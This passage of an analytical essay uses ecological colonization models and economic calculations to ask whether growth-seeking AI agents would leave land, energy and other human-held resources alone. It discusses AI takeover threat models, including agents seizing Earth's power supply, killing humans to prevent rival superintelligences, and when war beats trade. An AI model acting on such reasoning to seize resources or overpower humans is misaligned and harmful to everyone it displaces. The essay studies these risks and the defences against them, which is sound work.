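The holder persists only if its vacancy rate is below 0.4 percent a year, so it must keep the average patch for more than 250 years. But then it has the higher lifetime number and would eventually push the expander out. So full preemption doesn't produce a stable division either, except at exactly 0.4 percent, where the two tie.

The threshold equals the expander's vacancy rate multiplied by 0.1/0.5, the ratio of the two colonization rates, so it falls as the expander's sites last longer. If they lasted ten times as long, the holder's vacancy rate would have to stay below 0.04 percent. Good maintenance by AI agents would therefore be bad for holders, even if the agents never broke a law.

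### What vacating means for humans

People give up property without anyone forcing them out. They sell it, go bankrupt, or die and leave it to heirs who prefer to sell. A mining claim or a broadcasting licence can lapse when its owner stops paying the fees. Most houses and firms come up for sale far more often than once in 250 years.

That comparison overstates the danger, though, because a patch stays with humans when one human sells it to another, or when heirs inherit it and keep it. In the model, a patch is vacant only when both sides can compete for it, so the relevant rate is how often human property comes onto a market where expansionist agents can bid.

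Sellers also get paid, unlike displaced weeds. Someone who sells a farm to an AI-run company at a good price may be better off and can use the money to buy another farm, which in the model would raise the seller's colonization rate. But if people spend the money on living well instead, the human share of land and power keeps falling, even though each seller was happy to make the trade.

This makes the rules about leaving as important as the rules about eviction. A law could forbid the sale of some land, which would lower the vacancy rate, or bar AI agents from bidding, which would keep vacated patches for humans. Either rule would protect landholders better than stronger protections against eviction, as long as the state could keep enforcing it. Land rights have failed often enough in human history that continued enforcement isn't safe to assume.

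Giving humans first refusal on vacated patches would hardly help in this example. If the holder won every vacated patch that one of its colonists reached, its losses would fall only from 1.6 to about 1.5 percent a year. It loses patches because so few of its colonists find a vacant one. The rule would work much better if people could see which patches were for sale and bid on them, as buyers usually can.

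Rare failures of defence also matter. In the example, an expander's colonist arrives at each of the holder's patches about once every two years. If 1 percent of those arrivals took the patch, the holder would lose another 0.48 percent of its patches a year. That is more than it gains from new patches, so the holder would slowly shrink even if it never left a patch voluntarily. The strength of the defence premise therefore depends on how many attempts are made as well as how often they fail.

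### Advantages of being there first

Long residence gave occupants no advantage when they could be displaced, but it can in Kisdi and Geritz's yearly model. They considered a weaker species whose adults live much longer than the stronger species' adults, for example with 90 percent surviving each year compared with 60 percent. When both species produce few seeds, whichever is common keeps the other out. When the long-lived species is common, it occupies so many sites that most of the stronger species' seeds land on adults and die.

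This is probably the best case in the models for humans who are weaker than AI agents but already hold nearly everything. It requires that the agents can start few new sites and can't keep them running for long, and that failed colonists are lost. When Kisdi and Geritz let seeds lie dormant until the adult above them died, the incumbent's advantage shrank. If dormant seeds almost never died, the stronger species could invade whenever it could survive at all. An AI agent with money in the bank can wait for a vacancy and lose very little, so it is more like a dormant seed than a seed that dies.

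A third species can also protect a holder. Edwards and Schreiber modelled a quick colonizer, a species that overgrows it, and a species that only keeps the space it has. They based an example on animals attached to underwater rocks in Massachusetts. Fast-spreading bryozoans, which form thin crusts, have a lifetime number of 14. A soft coral that grows upward and resists overgrowth would normally need a higher number to survive beside them. But a colonial sea squirt smothers the bryozoans and opens up space. If it overgrows them at a rate of 0.12 a month, the coral needs a lifetime number of only about 11.5.

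The parameter estimates are rough, but the mechanism could apply to AI. A government or a rival group of AI agents might take sites from expansionist agents, leaving more vacancies for holders. It would have to be unable or unwilling to take the holders' sites too. The coral's shape guarantees this in the rock community, but with AI agents someone would have to arrange it. A third party strong enough to dislodge expansionist agents could presumably dislodge humans too.

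Differences between habitats can also allow coexistence. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* gives a general form of the 4 percent result: an occupant with lifetime number *r* leaves a share *1/r* of the space empty, and a newcomer can enter only if it can grow with that much space. With several kinds of habitat, a species can lose in one and win in another, and models with several habitats allow stable coexistence over a wide range of rates even under strict preemption. Humans would need to have the higher lifetime number somewhere, most plausibly in places with air, water and a mild climate. This is the same argument as Bardi's example of grass above the treeline, and it works only if AI agents do worse than humans in those places, where data centres seem to do well so far.

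Priority can also apply to a shared flow of resources, such as electricity or water. *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019) finds that when some species draw on a single resource before others, they can coexist only if the later ones can manage on less. If a law gave humans first claim to electricity, AI agents could persist beside them on what was left. Without such a law, humans might get only the remainder, which could be less than they need to stay alive.

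### When habitat disappears

So far, the number of usable patches has stayed fixed. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994) models the permanent destruction of some of them. In the model, the strongest competitor dies out first because it is the slowest to colonize, even though it is often the most common species in the remaining habitat.

If *D* is the destroyed share, the stronger competitor settles at

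*p₁ = 1 − D − m/c₁*

With *m* = 0.1 and *c₁* = 0.2, that is 50 percent minus *D*, so the competitor disappears once half the habitat is destroyed, even though the other half is intact. Each of its patches lasts ten years on average and sends out two colonists in that time. If half of all patches are useless, one of the two colonists is wasted on average. The other is just enough to replace the original patch, but only if it never lands on a patch the competitor already holds. Some colonists do, so the competitor declines.

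The colonizer, with *c₂* = 0.8, gains from this at first:

| Habitat destroyed | Competitor's share | Colonizer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| 50% | 0 | 37.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 17.5% |
| 87.5% | 0 | 0 |

As habitat is destroyed, the colonizer's share of the original landscape rises from 25 to 37.5 percent while its rival declines. Further destruction then reduces the colonizer's share too.

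The full loss takes a long time to appear. If half the patches were destroyed at random overnight, the competitor's share would immediately fall from 50 to 25 percent. Even with no further destruction, it would fall to about 7 percent after 50 years and about 4 percent after a century, and it could not recover. Tilman, May and colleagues call such delayed extinctions, caused by past destruction, a debt.

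Zhang, Bearup and colleagues (2023), in *Complex nonmonotonic responses of biodiversity to habitat destruction*, found the same order of loss in larger communities of up to 25 species when they varied both the amount of habitat and how connected it was. The best competitor was always lost first. Its decline helped the second-best, which then held back the third, and so on down the ranking, so diversity rose and fell several times during its overall decline.

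Under preemption, the decline can be more sudden. Kisdi and Geritz found cases in which the stronger species keeps a substantial population as habitat shrinks, then collapses to zero without becoming rare first. Restoring the habitat to its previous level doesn't bring the stronger species back, because the weaker species now occupies the remaining sites and keeps it out. This happens only if the weaker species' adults live long enough compared with the stronger one's, as machines might outlive the people or firms they compete with.

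The effect of habitat destruction also depends on how it is arranged. Loehle argues in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited* that the 1994 equations describe a uniform drop in the number of successful offspring. This fits destruction in small, scattered pieces, where seeds from all over the habitat land on ruined ground, but not destruction in one large block. On a grid of 100 by 100 sites, clearing a central square of 30 by 30 destroys 9 percent of the habitat, but only plants along its edge lose seeds to it, so the effect on the remaining plants is like a loss of 0.66 percent.

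Loehle also points out that repeated disturbance is worse for strong competitors than permanent loss. Disturbance raises the vacancy rate, *m*. In the running example, doubling *m* from 0.1 to 0.2 eliminates the competitor and raises the colonizer's share of patches from 25 to 75 percent, because the emptied patches remain usable. Frequent crises that forced people to sell or move would have the same effect, even if no land were ruined.

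The size of real extinction debts is less certain. Ecologists often estimate extinctions by reversing the curve that relates the number of species to area. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) notes that these estimates are almost always much higher than observed extinctions, and that this gap gave rise to the idea of a debt. Some of the gap may come from the method rather than from delayed extinctions.

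Humans and bounded agents would lose habitat if farmland were turned into solar fields or a town's power supply were diverted to data centres. This is worse for them than the destruction in the 1994 model, because expansionist agents can use the converted patches. With half the landscape converted, the competitor still disappears, but the colonizer ends up with 87.5 percent of the landscape instead of 37.5 percent.

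Preemption reduces the harm from habitat loss but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example with secure property rights, suppose that half the patches become useless to the holder but remain useful to the expander. Half of all vacancies are then useless to the holder, so its losses rise from 1.6 to 1.8 percent a year, and the highest vacancy rate at which it can persist falls from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. A holder that never vacates its patches loses only those that are converted.

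Most human settlements are not like that. A farming district needs new farmers to replace those who retire, and the newcomers need land, suppliers and customers within reach. If half of the district's farms were converted in scattered plots, the others could carry on for decades under secure ownership while fewer and fewer found successors. By Loehle's reasoning, converting the same amount of land in one block at the edge of the district would leave the remaining farms far better able to find them.

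## Whether a growth-seeking agent would leave settled resources alone

An AI agent, unlike a seed, can choose where it goes, so the margin premise depends on how much the agent would gain from new sites and from settled ones.

### The case for leaving

Escaping Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy. Ignoring air resistance and the weight of the fuel, sending one kilogram away from Earth for good takes about 63 megajoules, compared with about 3 from the Moon. An agent that meant to build mostly in space would therefore want its mines and factories there too.

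A forum user, archeon (2023), in *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, also lists water and weather among Earth's disadvantages, and adds that clearing vegetation to reach minerals would cause sandstorms. In archeon's view, an agent could cover the Moon's entire surface with power plants and computers to a height of 100 metres. When a reader objected that the Moon's temperature swings are bad for silicon, archeon agreed but still preferred them to Earth's water, weather and gravity.

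Heat limits how many machines an agent could run on Earth. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space, while humans use roughly 20 terawatts. If machines released another 1,200 terawatts from nuclear fuel or from power beamed down from orbit, Earth would have to warm by about 0.6°C to radiate the extra heat, not counting feedbacks. An agent that started at today's human energy use and grew by 15 percent a year would reach that level in about 29 years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight. Space has room for far more machines, but no air or water to carry their heat away. A radiator at 27°C sheds at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so computers in orbit need large radiators.

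On Earth, an agent would face humans with weapons that could destroy its computers and power supply, while on asteroids it would have nobody to fight or pay. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans would fight back, and that rapid industrial growth could kill them as a side effect only if they had lost nearly all their power almost at once.

Earth would still have value to an agent despite these problems. In archeon's account, an agent could overcome all of them, but it would have to give up something else it could have done with the same effort. This is the best form of the case for leaving, and it holds as long as the agent's effort is scarce.

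### Taking both

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, reply that the agent doesn't have to choose between new resources and settled ones. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their 2025 book, they compare humans with chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although humans have plenty of land elsewhere and some people work hard to protect them. Hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, but people want timber and farmland, and they can clear a chimpanzee forest without giving up any land they already have.

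They also point out that even an AI agent that wanted only a few solar systems would have to build its first factories and launch sites on Earth, with materials from Earth. If it cared nothing for humans, it might ruin the planet in the process.

Yudkowsky puts a number on the loss from sparing Earth in his MIRI essay. He imagines an agent that encloses the Sun in solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that hits Earth is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

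*πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰*

This is a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky then takes the same share of $170 billion, his figure for the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, and gets about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but a stranger who asks for it will probably get nothing, because Arnault's wealth has very little to do with whether he wants to send it.

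Sparing Earth is easier for an agent that already wants to if it means giving up very little energy, but the small loss doesn't give an agent a reason to want to. An agent that values only its energy income would choose a full Dyson sphere over one with a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth, because the full sphere yields slightly more energy. In a larger solar system, the difference would be a smaller fraction of the total, but the agent would still choose the full sphere.

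The comparison with Arnault leaves out the difficulty of taking resources from others. Arnault already has the money the stranger asks for, but an agent would have to take the sunlight from humans. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that a large frontier doesn't protect Earth, but not that taking Earth would be easy. He assumes it would be because he is writing about superintelligences.

His figure also applies to the end of the process, when the agent has already enclosed the Sun. For an agent with nothing in space, Earth would be nearly everything within its reach. The share of available resources the agent would give up by sparing Earth is therefore largest at the start, when humans are probably also best able to resist.

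Bounded agents could pose the same problem if their goals were less bounded than they looked. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent that wants only to paint one car red. It could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and then building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. An agent with many goals would pose the problem if more resources always helped with just one of them, even if the rest were easy to meet. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy agent might build an energetic one to do its work.

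### An example of dividing capital

A simple calculation shows how an agent might divide its capital between Earth and the frontier. The numbers are illustrative.

Let *q* be the share of settled resources that the agent has taken. Suppose the best of them, such as a power station next to a port, returns 50 percent a year. The agent takes the best first, so the return on the next one falls linearly from 50 percent to 10 percent as *q* goes from 0 to 1. Buying out or fighting the holder lowers the return by another 5 points. The next settled resource therefore returns *45 − 40q* percent, while the frontier returns 15 percent however much the agent invests there.

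The agent invests on Earth until the two returns are equal:

*45 − 40q = 15*, so *q = 0.75*

The agent takes three-quarters of all settled resources before it sends anything to the frontier. Those resources return 30 percent on average, twice the frontier's 15 percent. If the frontier also returned 30 percent, the agent would stop at a share of *q* = 0.375. A richer frontier does leave more of Earth to others, which is consistent with the case for leaving.

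But this holds only while capital is scarce, when any unit spent on Earth can't be spent on the frontier. Once the agent can fund every project that returns more than it costs, it no longer has to choose between them. Even the worst settled resource returns 5 percent after costs, so the agent takes all the settled resources too. How soon an agent would reach that point depends partly on how many times it could double before the frontier was full.

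The table shows what share of settled resources the agent takes when fighting or buying out holders costs more:

| Cost of taking | Frontier returns 15% | Frontier returns 30% | Capital no longer scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 75% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 10 points | 62.5% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 points | 37.5% | 0 | 75% |
| 35 points | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 50 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the frontier returns 15 percent, the agent leaves Earth entirely alone only when the cost reaches 35 points, seven times the original figure. Even then, it comes back for 37.5 percent of Earth once it has capital to spare. Humans might take its long absence as proof that it had no interest in Earth.

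The table applies the cost to each resource taken, which suits purchases better than war. A war might cost about the same whether the agent wanted a tenth of Earth or all of it. Suppose that taking every settled resource would use 100 units of capital, and that a fixed yearly cost replaces the 5-point one. With the frontier at 15 percent, the agent would take either nothing or 87.5 percent, and war would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 15 units a year. With plentiful capital, the agent would take everything if war cost less than 30 units a year. So deterrence could work perfectly for a long time and then fail all at once. Levin similarly expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

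Ecologists have a standard theory of how animals choose between habitats, the ideal free distribution, which Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas proposed around 1970. "Ideal" means that each animal knows how good every habitat is, and "free" means that it can enter any of them. The best habitat fills first. As it gets crowded, the next best becomes equally attractive, and animals spread out until none could do better by moving. If two people throw bread to ducks and one throws twice as fast, about two-thirds of the ducks should end up in front of the faster thrower. The theory gives animals no reason to leave a rich habitat empty just because there is a larger one elsewhere.

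Each duck considers only its own share of the bread, while a single owner also counts what each new machine takes from its others. If many separate agents entered Earth's markets and split the returns equally, each would earn the average, *45 − 20q* percent, and more would enter until that average matched the return at the frontier. If the frontier returned 30 percent, they would take 75 percent of settled resources, twice as much as a single owner would. If it returned 15 percent, they would take everything. Splitting one agent into many competing ones could therefore leave holders worse off.

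Fretwell and Lucas also described a "despotic" version, in which residents keep newcomers out of good habitat and the newcomers must settle in worse habitat. AI agents would move to the frontier for this reason only if the holders of settled resources had enough legal or physical power to keep them out, so the margin premise would depend on the defence premise.

### An agent that doesn't care about Earth

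In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to test claims, such as Tipler's, that AIs would simply leave. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent spreads its resources over the regions and acts in each one, which may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

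Now suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that uses some resources but returns at least as much, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. They prove that if the humans' region offers a cheap lunch, and the resources it yields let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of the agent's best plans take resources from the humans. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

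They illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose the humans' region has four bits that the agent doesn't value, and the frontier has four bits, all 0. Using only the frontier, the agent must burn two bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the humans' four bits instead, it can turn all four frontier bits into 1s. If the frontier has 40 zeros, the agent ends up with 20 ones if it leaves the humans alone and 22 if it doesn't. Taking the humans' bits adds two ones in both cases. That is a 100 percent improvement with the small frontier and a 10 percent improvement with the large one, but the agent still does best by taking them.

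Even if the agent values the humans' region, it doesn't leave the region alone. It burns the bits there or sets them to 1, and at most one 0 remains. Humans who liked their region as it was would lose it in either case.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Tipler's claim doesn't follow from there being more energy elsewhere. Its defenders would have to argue that an agent would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living things hold about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre on average.

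Their theorem doesn't rule out that defence could deter the agent. A "cheap lunch" by definition involves no permanent loss, so the theorem doesn't apply if a fight would destroy machines that the agent could never replace. The model also counts only the final state of the universe. If waiting lost it nothing, an agent could do as well by taking Earth last, after thousands of years, as by taking it first, though the delay would matter enormously to the people who lived during it.

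The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can also find the best possible plan, which no real system can do. They say the model is not suited to working out when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. The model also does not represent other agents that plan and respond, except by assuming that its agent can predict what they will do.

### Whether one agent can do both

If agents that were good at expanding were bad at taking settled resources, it would matter less that they wanted both new and settled resources. There are some reasons to expect such a trade-off.

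Machines built for one place often work badly in another. Equipment for an asteroid has to withstand radiation and vacuum and shed its heat through radiators, and it might be useless for running a steelworks or holding a city. An agent far from Earth also couldn't direct a fight or a negotiation there, because its signals would take too long to arrive. A signal from Earth takes just over a second to reach the Moon, between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star.

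Legal standing could also separate the two roles. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that today's AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. These systems cannot own property or enforce contracts, so an agent acting for itself couldn't buy a farm in its own name. But it wouldn't need legal title to mine an asteroid if nobody was there to stop it.

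These limits apply to a machine, a location or a legal person, and one owner can have many of each. A company could put one kind of machine on the Moon and another in Texas and run both with local copies of its software, and it already has the legal standing to buy farmland. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists two advantages of AIs over humans that make this easier. An AI can easily split into any number of copies, and it can merge what they learn in parallel into one mind.

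An AI agent could use what it earned by expanding to pay for a later contest over settled resources. Plants can't do this; a birch that has spread over a whole mountainside can't use its success to become an oak. Say the agent starts with 1 percent as much wealth as all holders of settled resources combined, and its wealth grows by 15 percent a year on the frontier while theirs grows by 3 percent. It would match them after about 42 years. Until then, whatever it spent on the frontier would be unavailable for a fight on Earth, as the trade-off requires, but rapid expansion would eventually make it a stronger competitor.

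Distance might restore the separation if far-off copies developed their own goals, because the fastest-expanding copies would then no longer share an owner with those near Earth. The nearby copies would still be there, however. A law could also create a trade-off by barring companies with large holdings in space from buying land or power on Earth, though someone would have to enforce it against very rich companies. Without something like this, the trade-off premise looks weak for the agents that matter most, those with enough capital to operate in both places.

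### Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

An agent that cared about humans even slightly would be more likely to spare them because doing so would take up so few of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considers a world in which AIs that defy their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

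An AI might care that much because training had left it with some regard for people, or because others who cared, such as aliens it met later, would offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at around 20 percent, which gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Even so, he guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 percent of the time and kill about half of all living people on average, partly because the AIs might kill many people to win. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

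A reader who replied to Greenblatt gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care about humans at all. The reader argued that training that instilled real concern for humans would probably have worked well enough to prevent the takeover. To illustrate slight concern, the reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1, a star used by humans as worth 10, and a star it uses itself as worth 1,000. This AI would give up nearly eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never let them have a single star.

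Greenblatt himself notes that slight concern for people wouldn't necessarily preserve Earth. An AI could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take as little as a trillionth of its resources. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes much more. An agent that wanted only to keep people alive could take nearly everything they have. Settled resources would be safe only if the agent cared that people kept their homes, land and power.

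The figure of one billionth also assumes a patient agent. If it waits a month and then fills the same galaxies, it loses only the few stars that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach that month. But in the earlier example, where the frontier returned 15 percent a year, an agent that stopped growing for a month would have over 1 percent less at every later date until the frontier was full. If it cared most about the next few decades, the same delay would take away a share of what it valued millions of times as large as the patient agent's loss.

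Protecting humans would also mean giving up more if several AIs were racing for the same territory, because an AI that slowed down to do so could lose a substantial part of that territory to the others. Greenblatt lists this among the cases in which a small motive to protect humans would fail. He also suggests that an AI might never get around to acting on such a tiny priority, as human organisations rarely do.

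Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that an AI might kill humans even if it didn't need their resources, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing them might be easier than protecting everything the AI owned from whatever they built next. An AI that had already gone to space would still have this reason to return. But it could also deal with the danger by watching humans closely or destroying their computers, so even a modest concern for their lives might save them.

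### Whether trade would pay better than taking

An agent that didn't care about humans might still prefer to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI agents should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because these rights would make peace more profitable than war for both sides.

They start from a situation without such rights. If one side attacks and the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have been better off at peace.

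Contracts add repeated small deals, each worth 3 to each side. An attack permanently ends the trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and the trading can continue.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value an agent puts on later gains. A small discount would just mean that peace takes more deals to pay off, which they say is generally the effect of including it, but a large one can make attacking pay better however long trade could last. An agent that could invest what it seized at 15 percent a year should discount later gains at about that rate. With one deal a day, it would earn 1,095 a year, and an endless series of such years would be worth about 1,095/0.15, or 7,300, today, which is more than it would gain by attacking. With one deal a week, the series would be worth only about 1,040, which is less than it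 would gain by attacking.

If the frontier returned 30 percent, even daily trade would be worth only about 3,650 and the agent would attack. In the allocation example, a richer frontier spared more of Earth because capital had a better use elsewhere. Here it makes an attack more tempting because the agent could immediately invest whatever it seized at the frontier. A rich frontier could therefore help or harm Earth's holders, depending on whether seizing Earth mostly uses up capital or supplies it.

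Even when peace is better for both sides, it also depends on trust. If one side expects the other to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by keeping the peace. For peace to hold, each side must think the other is at least 30 percent likely to keep it if trade is worth 7,300, and at least about 91 percent likely if trade is worth 5,100.

Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence about humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side had work or goods that the other wanted, and neither could easily replace the other with copies of itself.

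Trade can last only if humans keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than humans, so their case rests on comparative advantage. They describe a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them instead, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI could pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it were better at maintenance, and use its own capacity for something more valuable.

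Yudkowsky accepts this principle and gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. To have 30 of each without trade, Freedonians work 26 hours and Sylvanians 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonians work 25 hours and Sylvanians 45. Both countries work fewer hours, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

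But the calculation only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there, but that those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. After the car arrived, a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. A human who sells labour to an AI likewise uses food, space and energy, and the AI may have a better use for those resources.

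Salib and Goldstein largely concede this point. They write that an AI limited by energy will prefer to do the work itself, seize the world's power production and let humans starve. Trade can last if the AI is limited by something humans don't need, such as specialised computer chips, because it can then spare energy to trade for their work. Sunlight in space might create these conditions for a while by making energy plentiful while chips stay scarce. Once an agent had finished Yudkowsky's Dyson sphere, it would already be collecting all the Sun's light, and energy could become the limit again.

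*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI agents have another reason to respect property rights, because the rights would also protect them from one another. It proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own software and the computers they need to exist. This could give agents of similar strength a reason to uphold the law among themselves. Humans would benefit only if the agents kept them in the arrangement, and a group of agents could agree to respect one another's property while dividing up everyone else's.

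Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights from AI agents, including the right to copy themselves without oversight. They think that AI agents could otherwise soon far outnumber humans and upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. Copying is also how an expansionist agent would colonize the frontier, so the peace they describe requires someone to control how fast AI agents spread, including in places where humans have no police or courts.

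## Models of expansion into space, and how long the frontier lasts

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled how colonists would behave in space if nobody could control how fast they spread. The colonists could be people, machines or anything else that can travel between stars and multiply. Hanson mainly wanted to know whether alien colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago without leaving obvious signs. But his model has fast expanders on a frontier and settled regions behind them, the same arrangement people have in mind when they expect AI agents to leave Earth alone.

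### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft that carries what it needs to start a colony at an oasis. The colony builds up resources and later uses them to launch more seeds. Each oasis is a patch, and in his model the first seed to land keeps it, because Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star from far away.

Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* seeds must set out for one to arrive, then each colony founds on average

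*G = N/A*

new colonies. Waiting longer before the launch raises *N*, because the colony has more to spend. Flying further raises *A*. Colonists and their descendants can stay at the front only if

*G ≥ 1*

which means that each colony at least replaces itself. Many strategies pass this test, and the one that wins the front has the highest average speed, *x/T*, where *x* is the distance flown in one generation and *T* is the time from one landing to the next.

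At a stable front, *G* is exactly one. A colony there may launch thousands of seeds, but on average only one of them founds a new colony. If the leading colonies each founded two, some could launch seeds a little earlier or send them a little further, lose more of them and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, and this would continue until no colony could spread faster and still replace itself.

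This can happen even if no colonist wants to win, as long as colonists differ in how fast they expand, pass their habits on, and are too far apart for anyone to hold them back. The slower ones fall behind, as slow dispersers do at the edge of a spreading animal population, and the colonists left at the front are those who put almost all their resources into speed.

Colonies would devote a lot of resources to making tougher seeds, for example. If only one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the death rate along the way raises survival to one in a million. A colony could therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

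This gives the trade-off premise some support, because colonists who put everything into launching seeds have little left for seizing what others hold. But selection takes many generations to produce such colonists, and the agents that matter most to humans would be at the very start of that process.

### Why colonists would use the home system first

Hanson found that colonists at the front should wait until growth at their oasis slows before they launch seeds. To see why, suppose for illustration that a colony starts with one unit of resources, which doubles every year for 20 years and every two years after that. Each seed requires 16 units and flies at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds are lost in every light year of flight.

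| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one seed survives | Years per generation | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 6 light years | 22 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 65,536 | 16 light years | 52 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 262,144 | 18 light years | 60 | 0.30 |
| 40 | about 67 million | 26 light years | 92 | 0.28 |

The colony takes four years to accumulate the resources for one seed. After that, each doubling of its resources lets its seeds reach one light year further. While a doubling takes one year, waiting lowers the average wait per light year, because it spreads the first four years over a longer flight. By year 20 the colony has waited an average of 1.25 years for each light year of range. The next light year would take two more years and raise that average, so the colony should leave.

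Hanson proves the result for two cases, one where seeds at the front face the same risk in every stretch of their flight, and one where the wave of colonists keeps a steady shape as it moves. He also applies it to our own future. If the first colonists followed roughly the same strategies as those at the front, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth here had begun to slow. His model holds technology fixed, but improving technology would probably be another reason to wait, since a faster ship that left later could overtake an earlier one.

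Hanson's colonists use the resources of their home solar system first, whereas people who expect a peaceful division usually imagine agents leaving early, while Earth still has plenty of room for them. The colonists might still use the asteroids before they touch anyone's farmland. But later in the paper, Hanson supposes that a colony starts with the resources that allow the fastest growth and moves to worse ones as these run out. In the solar system, the best starting resources are on Earth, because the factories and power stations are already there.

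### Who keeps the settled oases

Colonists who fall behind the front find most of the good oases occupied. They stay longer at each stop and settle for poorer ones. But in the 1998 model they still want to catch up, so few of them remain in any region for long after the front has passed. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists in a hurry can't use resources that allow only slow growth, so those resources survive.

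An oasis could therefore be safe if it were too poor to be worth taking, but Earth already supports fast growth. Hanson also notes that slower waves of colonists might follow and use what the first wave left. If a second wave moved at 79 percent of the first one's speed, it would fill about half as much space in the same time. These later waves would not make Earth safer, because all the waves start there.

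Hanson's 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, returns to the colonists who stay behind. A colony might launch nearly everything it has and still leave a few colonists at the oasis. If they stop competing to expand, they can develop what remains there. They soon become hard to remove, because an invader would have to send seeds across the desert, and Hanson expects this to take far more resources than the oasis is worth. The first occupants could therefore hold out indefinitely, and who lives in a region long after the front has passed would depend mainly on who chose to stay.

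Hanson's model comes closest to the expected division. The fastest expanders keep moving, while the occupants of settled oases stay in place, protected by preemption from later arrivals. These occupants also avoid the slow loss of patches that ruins holders in the ecological models with preemption, because they never have a reason to vacate.

He makes no great claims for it. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. Several of them are a poor fit for humans and AI agents today:

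| What Hanson assumes | The situation on Earth |
|---|---|
| Invaders must cross the space between stars, and most die on the way | Companies build and run AI agents on the same planet as the holders |
| Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has nearly the same | AI is improving quickly, and agents could come to have much better technology than the holders |
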